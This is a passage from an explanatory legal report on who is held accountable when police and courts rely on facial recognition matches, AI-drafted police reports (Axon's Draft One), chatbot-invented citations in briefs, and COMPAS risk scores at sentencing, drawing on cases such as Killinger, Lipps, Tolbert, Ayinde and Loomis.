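A single decision by an official with final authority, such as a police chief in some cities, can also count as policy.

Failure to train is the hardest of these to prove. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) requires "deliberate indifference", a standard well above negligence. The people who run the city must have done nothing even though they knew, or it was obvious, that employees were likely to violate people's rights without better training. The claimant usually needs to show a pattern of similar violations. In *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed a $14 million award to a man who had spent fourteen years on death row and had sued a prosecutor's office for hiding evidence from his lawyers. State courts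 had overturned four other convictions because the same office withheld evidence, but the Supreme Court thought those cases were too different from his to have alerted the office to the risk.

The Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence* (1980) that cities have no qualified immunity, so Killinger does not need an earlier case with similar facts to overcome that defence when suing Reno. But the Court ruled out punitive damages against cities in *City of Newport v. Fact Concerts* (1981), so he could win them only from Jager.

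Much of the evidence against Reno comes from its own officer and lawyers. Jager testified that the department's practice was to accept a face match from a reputable business as identification, and that he had made as many as hundreds of arrests this way. The city's lawyers wrote that officers considered the Peppermill's software "so reliable" that they asked the casino to help identify suspects. The department had no policy on the technology, although a 2017 model policy from the US Department of Justice described face matches as advisory and insufficient for probable cause. The amended complaint alleges that hundreds of city employees made thousands of unlawful arrests.

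"Thousands" will be hard to prove. The casino's software presumably identified the right person most of the time. An arrest can be unlawful even when the suspect turns out to be guilty, because a court considers only what the officer knew at the time. But a trespasser whom the software correctly identified has little reason to sue. Reno may therefore have had a long-standing unlawful practice and very few complaints about it, and the city can cite *Connick* to argue that it had no warning.

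Killinger has a good answer to this. The majority in *Connick* stressed that prosecutors learn the law before they start the job, whereas police officers may know nothing of the relevant constitutional rules until their department teaches them. If officers regularly arrest people because of a casino's software, it is fairly obvious that they need to know what a match can prove.

Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance*, reported in September that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people, were supporting Killinger. By mid-October, the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. No decision on the city's liability has been reported since.

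### Why missing training helps the officer and hurts the city

Poor training does not itself give an officer immunity, because courts compare the officer with a hypothetical reasonable officer who knows the decided cases. But the surrounding facts still influence judges. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court counted superiors' approval in favour of officers who had relied on a faulty warrant. An arrest looks more like a reasonable mistake if it followed normal practice and a sergeant approved it. A lack of training also makes punitive damages less likely, since these generally require malice or reckless indifference to the victim's rights.

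These facts all support the claim against the city. If nobody taught Jager the limits of a match, Reno may have failed to train him. If his colleagues all did the same, there was probably a custom. But if Reno had trained him properly in 2022 and told him in writing never to arrest on a match alone, Jager would have looked much more at fault, and Reno could have said that he broke its rules.

The city attorney's office can best defend Jager by arguing that he did what Reno officers normally do, but Killinger needs to prove the same thing to win against Reno. Jager has since attended a training session and says he would not make the same arrest again. That should prevent some future mistakes, but Killinger may not be able to use it to show fault, because a federal rule of evidence generally bars claimants from using a defendant's later improvements to prove blame.

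It makes some sense to move liability from a new officer to the organisation that employed him without instructing him, because the organisation can train everyone at once. But a claimant could lose against the officer because the law was too unclear to hold him liable, and then lose against the city because its failure was merely negligent.

In some parts of the country, the same lack of precedent that protects an officer can also defeat a failure-to-train claim against the city, even though the city has no formal immunity. The federal appeals court for several Midwestern states, including North Dakota, held in *Szabla v. City of Brooklyn Park* (2007), a case about a police dog, that a city cannot be deliberately indifferent to a right that courts have not yet clearly established.

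### Fargo: five months in jail

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists the case of Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee on a warrant obtained by Fargo police. The police suspected her of using a fake military ID to take money from banks in the Fargo area. She was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | An unidentified woman | Took money from banks in the Fargo area |
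| Before the arrest | West Fargo police | Ran a facial recognition search that produced Lipps's name |
| Before the arrest | A Fargo detective | Compared the suspect with pictures of Lipps and sought a warrant |
| 14 July 2025 | US Marshals | Arrested Lipps in Tennessee |
| 14 July to 30 October | Tennessee authorities | Held her for 108 days |
| 30 October | North Dakota authorities | Took her to Fargo |
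| December | Lipps's lawyer | Produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee |
| 19 December | Fargo police | Interviewed her |
| 24 December | Prosecutors and the jail | Dropped the charges and released her |

Lipps spent 163 days in jail. Ordinary bank records cleared her, and detectives could have sought them before the arrest. After the arrest, each official had a reason to leave the question of her guilt to someone else. The marshals had a warrant to carry out. Tennessee's courts could do little, because the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. Doran* (1978) that once a governor has granted extradition, that state's courts may not reconsider whether there was probable cause for the charge. A prisoner can argue that she was not in the other state when the crime took place, but she has to prove it from jail and to a high standard.

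In March 2026 Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged errors in the investigation but did not apologise to Lipps. He said the neighbouring West Fargo department had bought its own facial recognition system without telling Fargo's senior officers, who would not have allowed its use. Fargo adopted a policy barring its officers from relying on results from that system.

Zibolski accepted that his detectives had made mistakes, but said that his department's leaders had not known about or approved the search. Under *Monell*, a city is much less likely to be liable for an officer's unauthorised mistake than for a practice that its leaders tolerated. To overcome Zibolski's account, Lipps would need evidence that Fargo detectives regularly used West Fargo's results, or that their superiors should have seen the need for rules about searches by other agencies. Reno is in almost the opposite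 position, because Jager has testified that he followed normal practice.

She sued for $10 million in September 2026, and on 2 December news outlets reported that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case. In ruling on that request, a judge assumes the facts she alleges are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The court has not yet ruled.

Any claim against the detective has to overcome the warrant, under a test much like the one Woodruff failed to meet. The detective looked at Lipps's pictures and found a resemblance, which a judge may treat as evidence separate from the software's result, despite the ACLU's argument about look-alikes in Woodruff's case. If the warrant application did not mention the search, the omission could matter, as it did to Judge Meredith in the Kentucky case.

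Lipps was detained for five months, which gives her an argument that Woodruff and Killinger did not have. In *Baker v. McCollan* (1979), a Texas sheriff's office held the wrong man for three days over a New Year weekend because his brother had used his name. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because the warrant was valid and jailers do not have to investigate every prisoner who says he is innocent. But the Court added that detention on a valid warrant, despite repeated protests of innocence, could become unconstitutional after a certain time, though it did not say how long. Lipps has a strong case that five months is too long, but she would also have to show who was responsible for the delay, and Fargo did not run the jail where she spent the first 108 days.

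### A mistaken arrest without immunity

Qualified immunity does not protect every officer who arrests the wrong person. In *Heath Box v. Broward County* (2025), a federal court denied it to Florida deputies who had arrested Jennifer Heath Box as she left a cruise ship on Christmas Eve 2022. The warrant was for a woman with a similar name who was 23 years younger. The court held that the deputies could not ignore obvious differences.

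The appeals court for the region had ruled similarly in *Cozzi v. City of Birmingham* (2018), denying immunity to an officer who arrested a man for robbing pharmacies even though the robber had tattoos on his arm and the man did not. In Woodruff's case, by contrast, the tattoo was on the innocent person's arm, and the detective had only read about it before seeking the warrant.

Jager also had contrary evidence in front of him, a genuine driving licence, when he arrested Killinger. But he could explain it away by supposing it was fake, while nobody can explain away a difference of 23 years. Jager saw no such discrepancy in Killinger's face, because the software had selected Killinger for looking like the barred man. The more accurately software finds people who resemble a suspect, the fewer visible differences there will be for an officer to ignore. People arrested because of a very good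 likeness may therefore have weaker claims than people arrested because of a clerical error, even if both are equally innocent.

### Who has paid

Nobody knows how many people US police have wrongly arrested after a false face match. In April 2026 Biometric Update counted Killinger's case as at least the twelfth, and noted that most of the people arrested were Black, though Killinger is white. The ACLU of Georgia lists more than a dozen cases, but its list runs to August 2025 and omits Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky. The true figure is probably higher, because police do not always tell suspects that software produced the lead.

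At least four of these arrests have led to a payment. The table covers those four and three others that have reached the courts.

| Person arrested | Result so far | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver | $110,000 settlement | City of Detroit |
| Robert Williams | $300,000 settlement | City of Detroit |
| Randal Quran Reid | Settlement | Sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana |
| Jason Killinger | Undisclosed settlement with the casino; suit against Jager and Reno continues | Peppermill casino |
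| Porcha Woodruff | Lost in the trial court | Nobody |
| Angela Lipps | Suit pending | Nobody yet |
| Robert Dillon | Suit pending | Nobody yet |

Reid's case shows how little a judge may learn before signing a warrant. Police in Georgia arrested him in November 2022 on an accusation of buying designer handbags in Louisiana with stolen credit cards. He had never been to Louisiana, but he spent six days in jail. The detective's affidavit attributed the identification to a "credible source" without revealing that the source was a face match. Under the warrant test, that omission was potentially much more serious than anything Woodruff could prove, but the case settled before any court ruled on it.

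None of the officers in these cases is known to have paid anything personally, and officers rarely do. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz collected records of civil rights cases from 81 US police agencies between 2006 and 2011. Governments paid about 99.98% of the money claimants received. Officers contributed in fewer than 1% of the cases that ended in payment, usually a small sum, and none of them paid any part of a punitive award. Statutes or union contracts required some cities to cover their officers. Other cities chose to, and a few paid even where local law forbade it.

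Nevada law generally requires a city to indemnify an employee unless the act fell outside his duties or was wanton or malicious. So if Du had denied Jager immunity for the arrest and Killinger had won, Reno would probably have paid. Killinger is still seeking money from Reno, but because Jager has immunity, Killinger must now also prove a custom or a failure to train. Qualified immunity therefore seems to protect the city's budget at least as much as the officer's savings. It also spares the officer the strain of a trial on that claim, and perhaps some damage to his career.

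A legislature can make officers pay part of a judgment themselves. In 2020 Colorado made officers personally liable for 5% of a judgment under state law, up to $25,000, if their employer finds that they lacked a reasonable, good-faith belief that they were acting lawfully. Officers who trusted a match might well have had such a belief, particularly if they had no training. The employer may also be reluctant to find that its own officer acted in bad faith.

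No officer is known to have faced criminal charges over any of these arrests either. The main federal offence covers officials who wilfully deprive someone of a constitutional right, and in *Screws v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court held that this requires a specific intent to deprive the person of that right. An officer who believed he had the right person would rarely have that intent. Deliberately false reports are, in principle, easier to prosecute.

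Discipline requires much less proof, but there is little sign of it. For example, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon, who is on the ACLU's list for August 2024, after a false match. According to the ACLU's 2026 amended complaint on his behalf, Officer Scott O'Connell led the investigation and swore the affidavit. The department promoted O'Connell to corporal on 3 December 2024, less than four months after the arrest. His superiors may not have understood by then what had gone wrong, and a promotion does not rule out discipline later.

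Dillon has sued O'Connell personally, along with the city and two sheriffs' offices. The Jacksonville office has access to facial recognition systems, and the Pinellas County office operates the statewide system. He wants damages and immediate changes to their policies, according to ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, which adds that no law enforcement agency has ever apologised. Each of the three agencies can argue that another should have caught the mistake, and Dillon will have to prove a policy, custom or failure of training separately against each one.

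## Police reports and court filings drafted by AI

In most of the arrests described so far, several people handled the case before anyone went to jail, and each could blame someone else. A signed document makes that harder because it names one person and usually states what that person vouches for, such as having read a police report or checked a legal argument. If the statement is untrue, a court or an employer can punish the person for signing it without first working out which people or programs caused the harm.

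The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). A federal rule lets judges sanction lawyers who sign baseless papers in civil cases. A trial judge had used it to make a law firm pay for allegations that one of its lawyers had signed. The Court held that the judge could sanction only the lawyer, because the rule gave the signer a personal duty that he could not delegate. Under a later version of the rule, firms normally share the penalty, but the signer is still liable.

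An officer's accountability for a report depends a good deal on the wording above his signature. If he certifies that he has read the report when he hasn't, his employer can discipline him for that alone. For perjury, a prosecutor must prove that he made a false statement on oath and that he knew it was false or did not believe it.

### How Draft One produces a police report

Draft One is a program from Axon, which SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes as the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The digital rights group EFF examined it in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. A variant of ChatGPT turns the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera into a written account of the incident. The draft contains placeholders in square brackets where the officer should add what he saw, though he can delete them instead. He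 corrects the text and signs an acknowledgement that Draft One generated the report and that he has edited it to match his recollection. He then copies the text into the department's records system, and the draft disappears when he closes the window.

An Axon product manager told a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create more disclosure problems for its customers and for prosecutors. A colleague compared the program, Draft One, to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to keep every version of a report he is typing. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, while a Draft One report has two. EFF's argument is stronger, because an original Draft One draft would show what the AI wrote, while earlier versions of a typed report could only show the officer changing his own words.

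Suppose a driver keeps saying "yeah" while an officer talks to him about a gun in the car, and the final report states that the driver admitted the gun was his. The recording survives, so a defence lawyer can show that the sentence is false. To convict the officer of filing a false police report in California, however, a prosecutor must prove that he made the false statement knowingly and intentionally. The officer may have typed the sentence himself, or the software may have written it and he may have noticed the mistake and left it in. Or he may have skimmed the draft and missed the mistake, which is careless but not a crime under that law.

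Without the AI's draft, it is hard to rule out beyond reasonable doubt that the AI wrote the false sentence and the officer missed it. The program's log shows only that the officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement. EFF warns that an officer whose testimony contradicts his report could answer "the AI wrote that". That excuse would probably fail if the department had kept the draft and the sentence was not in it. A draft containing the sentence would be good evidence that the officer did not invent it, so keeping drafts also protects honest officers. In that case, a prosecutor would still have to show that he noticed the error, perhaps from how long he spent on the text or what he had plainly heard at the scene.

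Requiring an oath may not solve this problem. Under California's perjury law, an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true is equivalent to a knowing falsehood, which seems to cover signing an unread report. But under the state's standard instructions, jurors must acquit a defendant who actually believed the statement, even if mistakenly, so an officer can defend himself by saying he trusted the software and believed the report.

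### The California and Utah laws

Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which the legislature passed as SB 524, took effect in January 2026. The table compares the two laws.

| | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Names every AI program used and includes a fixed sentence about AI, on each page or in the text | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content |
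| Signature | The officer verifies that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies that he read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Records who used the AI and which recordings went into the report | No requirement |
| Penalty | None stated | Agency policy must warn that a breach may lead to discipline |

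A Utah officer vouches only for having reviewed the report, so if he reads it carefully and misses a false sentence, his certification is still true. A California officer who makes the same mistake has vouched for a false fact. That gives his employer a simpler case against him, although a criminal charge would still depend on what he knew.

California's rule on drafts covers only the first one, so an officer who asks the software for a second version can claim that a false sentence came from that version. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer cannot present it as the officer's earlier account. This seems fair if the officer had not yet approved the draft. The lawyer may still be able to use it to show what the officer changed.

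Because Draft One deleted its drafts, EFF pointed out that California police would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it. The simpler disclosure rule also has some practical value, because it can make AI-drafted reports easier to find. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, already required a disclosure in each report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 Draft One reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of their Draft One reports.

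Neither law is known to have led to a penalty against an officer. Neither requires judges to exclude a report that breaks the rules or gives the person named in the report a right to sue. In Utah's best-known error so far, Draft One picked up a Disney film playing in the background of a police call in Heber City and produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. The error was harmless because nobody would file such a report. According to SmarterArticles, a more worrying error would be a report that a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached toward it, because a tired reviewer could easily miss the difference and the false detail might be used to justify a shooting.

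A second Utah bill, *S.B. 205*, would have made each agency state which of the software's safeguards it required and which its employees could switch off. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0 in February 2026, but the House returned it in March without passing it.

Prosecutors may have more influence than either statute, because they can refuse a report without proving anything about the officer's state of mind. The prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative produced with AI. Other prosecutors have not gone as far. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) reported in September that the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, urged caution as more Michigan departments adopted the software. In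 November, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported on an email about disclosure that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had sent to police agencies.

### A detective's affidavit in Cleveland

An officer who applies for a search warrant swears to the facts in an affidavit, and a judge may act on it the same day. *Ohio v. Tolbert* concerns one sentence in such an affidavit.

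On 14 February 2024 a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another man, who walked home and died. Six days later, detectives watching a live feed from near the scene saw someone go to a shop. The person's build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's. The detectives sent pictures from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which gathers intelligence for police agencies. The centre used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet for similar faces. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

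Detective Michael Legg then swore that police had "received an identification" through the Fusion Center, and that the man was on parole at a specific apartment. He did not mention facial recognition or the other faces. In a brief supporting Tolbert, the ACLU and three other groups wrote that the centre's email had called him only a "likely match". The search report also carried a disclaimer that results were leads for officers to verify independently and should not be used in a court filing. Legg later acknowledged in court that he had received the disclaimer. The judge signed the warrant, and the police found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit in the apartment. A grand jury charged Tolbert with murder.

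Tolbert asked the trial court to exclude the evidence under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which set the test for false affidavits that Porcha Woodruff failed to meet in Detroit. The trial judge excluded it in January 2025. In September an appeals court reversed the order in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025) and sent the case back, because the judge had not decided whether Legg lied or was reckless, or whether the affidavit was enough to support the warrant without the disputed sentence. On 6 January 2026 the judge made those findings and excluded the evidence again. He found it more likely than not that the affidavit contained statements that "were deliberately false or showed reckless disregard for the truth". Prosecutors appealed three days later. The appeal was still undecided in June, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026), and no ruling has been reported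 since.

The building has three storeys and several apartments, so a sighting of the suspect there does not by itself justify searching Apartment 1. Prosecutors argue that police had seen him use a front door that leads only to that apartment, and the appeal may depend on this. Legg described the door in a report dated the day after he applied for the warrant, but he left it out of the affidavit. An affidavit that disclosed both the face search and the door might well have been enough to justify the search.

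Ohio also has a rule for officers who present their own inference to a judge as a fact. Under the state supreme court's decision in *State v. Castagnola* (2015), the warrant is invalid if the officer did this intentionally or with conscious indifference and the inference is significant. If the officer was merely negligent, the court adds the missing facts to the affidavit and reconsiders it. Tolbert argues that "identification" was an inference of this kind. If he is right, even an honest mistake by Legg would at least require a court to reconsider the warrant.

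No criminal charge or discipline against Legg has been reported. The judge's finding would not be enough to convict him of perjury, because the judge left open whether he lied or was reckless, and applied the lower civil standard of proof. Legg testified that detectives had compared the shop pictures with other images of Tolbert, so he could say that he honestly regarded the result as an identification. Charging him would also be difficult because the county prosecutor's office, which would normally make that decision, has argued on appeal that his affidavit contained no false statement.

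Discipline may not be any easier. News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* quotes the city's public safety director, Wayne Drummond, as saying in 2026 that Cleveland was not using facial recognition. A city that says this has probably not told its detectives how to describe a face search to a judge.

The consequences have fallen mostly on the prosecution. Ohio prosecutors who appeal this kind of order must certify that it has left their case too weak to pursue effectively, and they did so here. If the order stands, a man who may be guilty of murder could go free, while the detective whose sentence caused the problem keeps his job.

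### Prosecutors and invented citations

Lawyers sign their court filings too, and since 2023 many have signed briefs that cite nonexistent cases. A chatbot can invent a convincing case name, date and quotation. A private lawyer who files such a brief risks a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs, a complaint to the bar and a negligence claim from the client. A prosecutor has no paying client to bring such a claim, and the brief harms the defendant.

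In Nevada County, California, prosecutors opposed the release of Kyle Kjoller, who was being held without bail on gun charges. His lawyers found serious citation errors in the prosecutors' brief, and then similar errors in filings against other defendants. The district attorney, Jesse Wilson, admitted that a prosecutor had used AI in one of the other cases, and the office withdrew that filing. An appeals court refused without explanation to sanction the prosecutors over Kjoller's case. His lawyers took the matter to the California Supreme Court in October 2025, and it was still pending when the New York Times reported on it that November.

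A Wisconsin judge was stricter in February 2026, when he sanctioned the district attorney of Kenosha County for a brief that contained false citations and did not disclose the use of AI, and refused to consider the brief. This kind of sanction can weaken the prosecution's case, but it does not cost the prosecutor any money.

Kjoller could not realistically sue the prosecutor for damages over the brief, whatever the reason for the errors. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity for starting a prosecution and presenting the state's case. Paul Imbler had won his release from prison after a federal court found that the prosecution had used false testimony at his murder trial, and he then sued the prosecutor. The Court feared that without immunity, defendants would sue whenever they lost and prosecutors would let worries about liability affect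 their decisions. It accepted that some people wronged by dishonest prosecutors would get no damages from them, and pointed to criminal charges and professional discipline as the remaining safeguards.

Filing a brief is a core part of presenting a case, so the rule in *Imbler* almost certainly covers a brief with invented citations. *Imbler* does not prevent a judge from sanctioning the prosecutor. But the federal rule in *Pavelic* applies only to civil cases, so a judge in a criminal case usually has to rely on the court's general power over the lawyers who appear before it. Many US courts require bad faith before they use that power to impose a serious penalty. A prosecutor who failed to check a citation may therefore be harder to punish than a civil lawyer who made the same mistake.

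The legal position changes when a prosecutor swears to facts. In *Kalina v. Fletcher* (1997), King County prosecutor Lynne Kalina sought a warrant to arrest Rodney Fletcher for stealing computer equipment from a school. She filed the charge, a motion for the warrant and a statement of the facts, which she signed under penalty of perjury. In the statement, she wrote that Fletcher had no permission to enter the school, although he had done building work there, and falsely claimed that a shop employee had picked out his photograph. He spent a day in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

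The Supreme Court held that Kalina had absolute immunity for the charge and the motion, but not for the sworn statement. Anyone with knowledge of the facts could have signed that statement, so she had acted as a witness rather than a lawyer. She therefore had only the qualified immunity that a police officer has when applying for a warrant. If a prosecutor now asked a chatbot to write all three documents and signed them without reading them, an injured person could sue over invented facts in the sworn statement but not over invented law in the motion. The claimant would still have to show that the prosecutor was at least reckless about the truth.

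### The sanctions in *Ayinde*

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court in England set out what can happen to a lawyer who files invented citations. Dame Victoria Sharp and another judge heard two cases together. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five non-existent authorities in a homelessness claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research, which the judges found extraordinary.

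The court's powers run roughly from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Public criticism of the lawyer.
2. An order for costs, including a "wasted costs" order that the lawyer must pay personally.
3. Striking out the case, which may hurt the client more than the lawyer.
4. Referral to the lawyer's professional regulator, which can lead to suspension or the end of a career.
5. Proceedings for contempt of court, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.
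6. Referral to the police, who can investigate the offence of perverting the course of justice, with a maximum sentence of life.

More severe penalties require more serious fault. A lawyer who carelessly files an invented case can expect more than criticism, and Sharp considered referral to a regulator likely. Contempt requires proof that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Referral to the police is for the worst cases, in which a lawyer deliberately tries to interfere with justice.

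Forey denied using AI to find the cases but could not convincingly explain where they had come from. The court reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and then untruthfully denied it. Either would meet the threshold for contempt, so the judges did not need to determine whether a person or an AI had written the citations. A police officer whose AI draft has been deleted is in a much better position, because a false sentence in his report could also be explained by ordinary carelessness.

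The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings, because Forey was very junior, another judge had already criticised her publicly and ordered her to pay £2,000, and there were doubts about how well her seniors had supervised her. The judges referred her to the barristers' regulator and the solicitors in both cases to theirs. They also warned that future hearings would examine whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken steps to prevent such mistakes. Supervisors may therefore be held accountable even when a document names only the person they supervised.

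The problem has continued to grow. Researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings passed 1,000 entries in the first half of 2026. Many entries record only a warning, and a large share concern people who represented themselves. The database also omits invented cases that nobody noticed. Some judges have themselves issued AI-written rulings with false citations, but the sanctions imposed on lawyers do not apply to them.

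### Whether signing becomes a routine click

An officer who signs several AI drafts every shift, or a lawyer with a full caseload, may soon stop reading them closely. Supporters promote the software as a way to save time, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) notes, and this gives officers an incentive to skim. Checking a report against an hour of video could use up all the time the officer saved. Axon has also admitted to one police department that, on at least three occasions, a bug let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts. If the signature means only that someone clicked a box, it may be unfair to punish that person as though they had made a considered decision.

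Courts have had little sympathy for this argument from lawyers. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), private lawyers defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner filed motions with invented citations. One of them had got the citations from ChatGPT, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions had not checked them. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought the number of earlier cases showed that fines and embarrassment were not working. On this approach, the lawyer's fault is failing to check the citation, so it hardly matters whether it came from a chatbot, a client or a colleague, and a habit of clicking is no excuse.

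This works well for citations because the duty is clear and a breach is easy to detect: opposing lawyers have a reason to check, and anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute. A false sentence in a police report is much harder to find because somebody has to compare the report with the recording, and most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, often before anyone has watched all the video. The more serious penalties for a false report also depend on what the officer knew, so an officer who did not read the report has a defence that a lawyer lacks.

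Random checks could bring the two closer together. Suppose that an officer signs 400 drafts a year without reading them, and that ten contain a serious error. If supervisors compare a random 2% of reports with the recordings, the chance that they examine at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If they check 10% of reports, the chance rises to about 65%. Axon has offered another approach, an optional setting that puts obvious mistakes into a draft for the officer to remove. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but probably not those who skim it.

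If a department finds that an officer certified a report without reading it, it can discipline him for false certification without proving that he lied. Since January 2026, California agencies have had to keep the first draft, the name of the person who used the software and a record of the footage, but the statute does not require anyone to compare these records.

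## Wisconsin: sentencing with a risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading US decision on the use of risk scores at sentencing, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a score as long as the sentence remains their own decision. A judge cannot check a risk score the way a supervisor can check a police report against a recording, because the score is a forecast and nobody yet knows whether it will come true.

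### The charges and the score

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing under a Wisconsin procedure known as reading in.

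The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS, a commercial program from a company then called Northpointe, uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

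The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing an appropriate sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

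Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing and made three arguments under the constitutional right to due process:

1. He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret.
2. The score describes a group of similar people, and he had a right to an individual sentence.
3. COMPAS takes gender into account.

The state supreme court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. On the first, it noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers behind the score, such as his twelve previous arrests. This answers the argument only in part, since Loomis could confirm the arrests but still not find out how much they raised his score. On the second, the court noted that Horne had weighed other factors. On the third, it reasoned that men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. Loomis had also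 not proved that Horne relied on gender.

### What a judge may do with the score

Under the ruling, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may help the judge to assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment has to list these limits and should carry five warnings:

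1. Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
2. The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
4. COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
5. Northpointe developed it for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

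The limits are hard to apply because the permitted and forbidden uses often amount to the same decision. A judge who concludes that an offender is too dangerous for supervision in the community will usually send him to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the limits in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it, though only the judge can know which of the two happened.

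The warnings urge judges to be cautious but don't specify how much to discount the score or what probability of reoffending a "high" score stands for. This matters because mock jurors who see labels like "high risk" greatly overestimate the probabilities behind them, as *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) points out. Scores of this kind are moderately accurate. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73 on AUC, a standard measure of accuracy. If one person goes on to offend and another does not, a tool in this range gives the first a higher score about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

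The court accepted a secret formula, a group statistic and an unvalidated tool because it expected the judge to weigh the limitations of each. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but would have required judges to show they were doing this by discussing the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also wrote that the justices had not understood COMPAS. They had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers.

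### Appeal when the judge denies that the score mattered

At a later hearing, Horne said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what he told Loomis at sentencing. The sentence may still have been the same without the score, because Horne believed the prosecution's account of the shooting and considered it a serious aggravating factor. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had left COMPAS out.

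In Wisconsin, a defendant who challenges his sentence must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. The best evidence would be the judge's own reasoning, but the US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that nobody may question a judge about how he reached a decision. If a judge relies heavily on the risk score but gives the offence and the criminal record as reasons, the defendant has very little basis for an appeal.

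Some judges admit that a score changed their minds. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in a county jail, but Judge James Babler saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a hearing in 2013, one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. Babler then cut the prison term to eighteen months, which he thought he would probably have given without the scores. Zilly's term was shortened because Babler admitted that the scores had influenced him, and no rule could have forced him to admit it.

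### Why nobody can sue the judge

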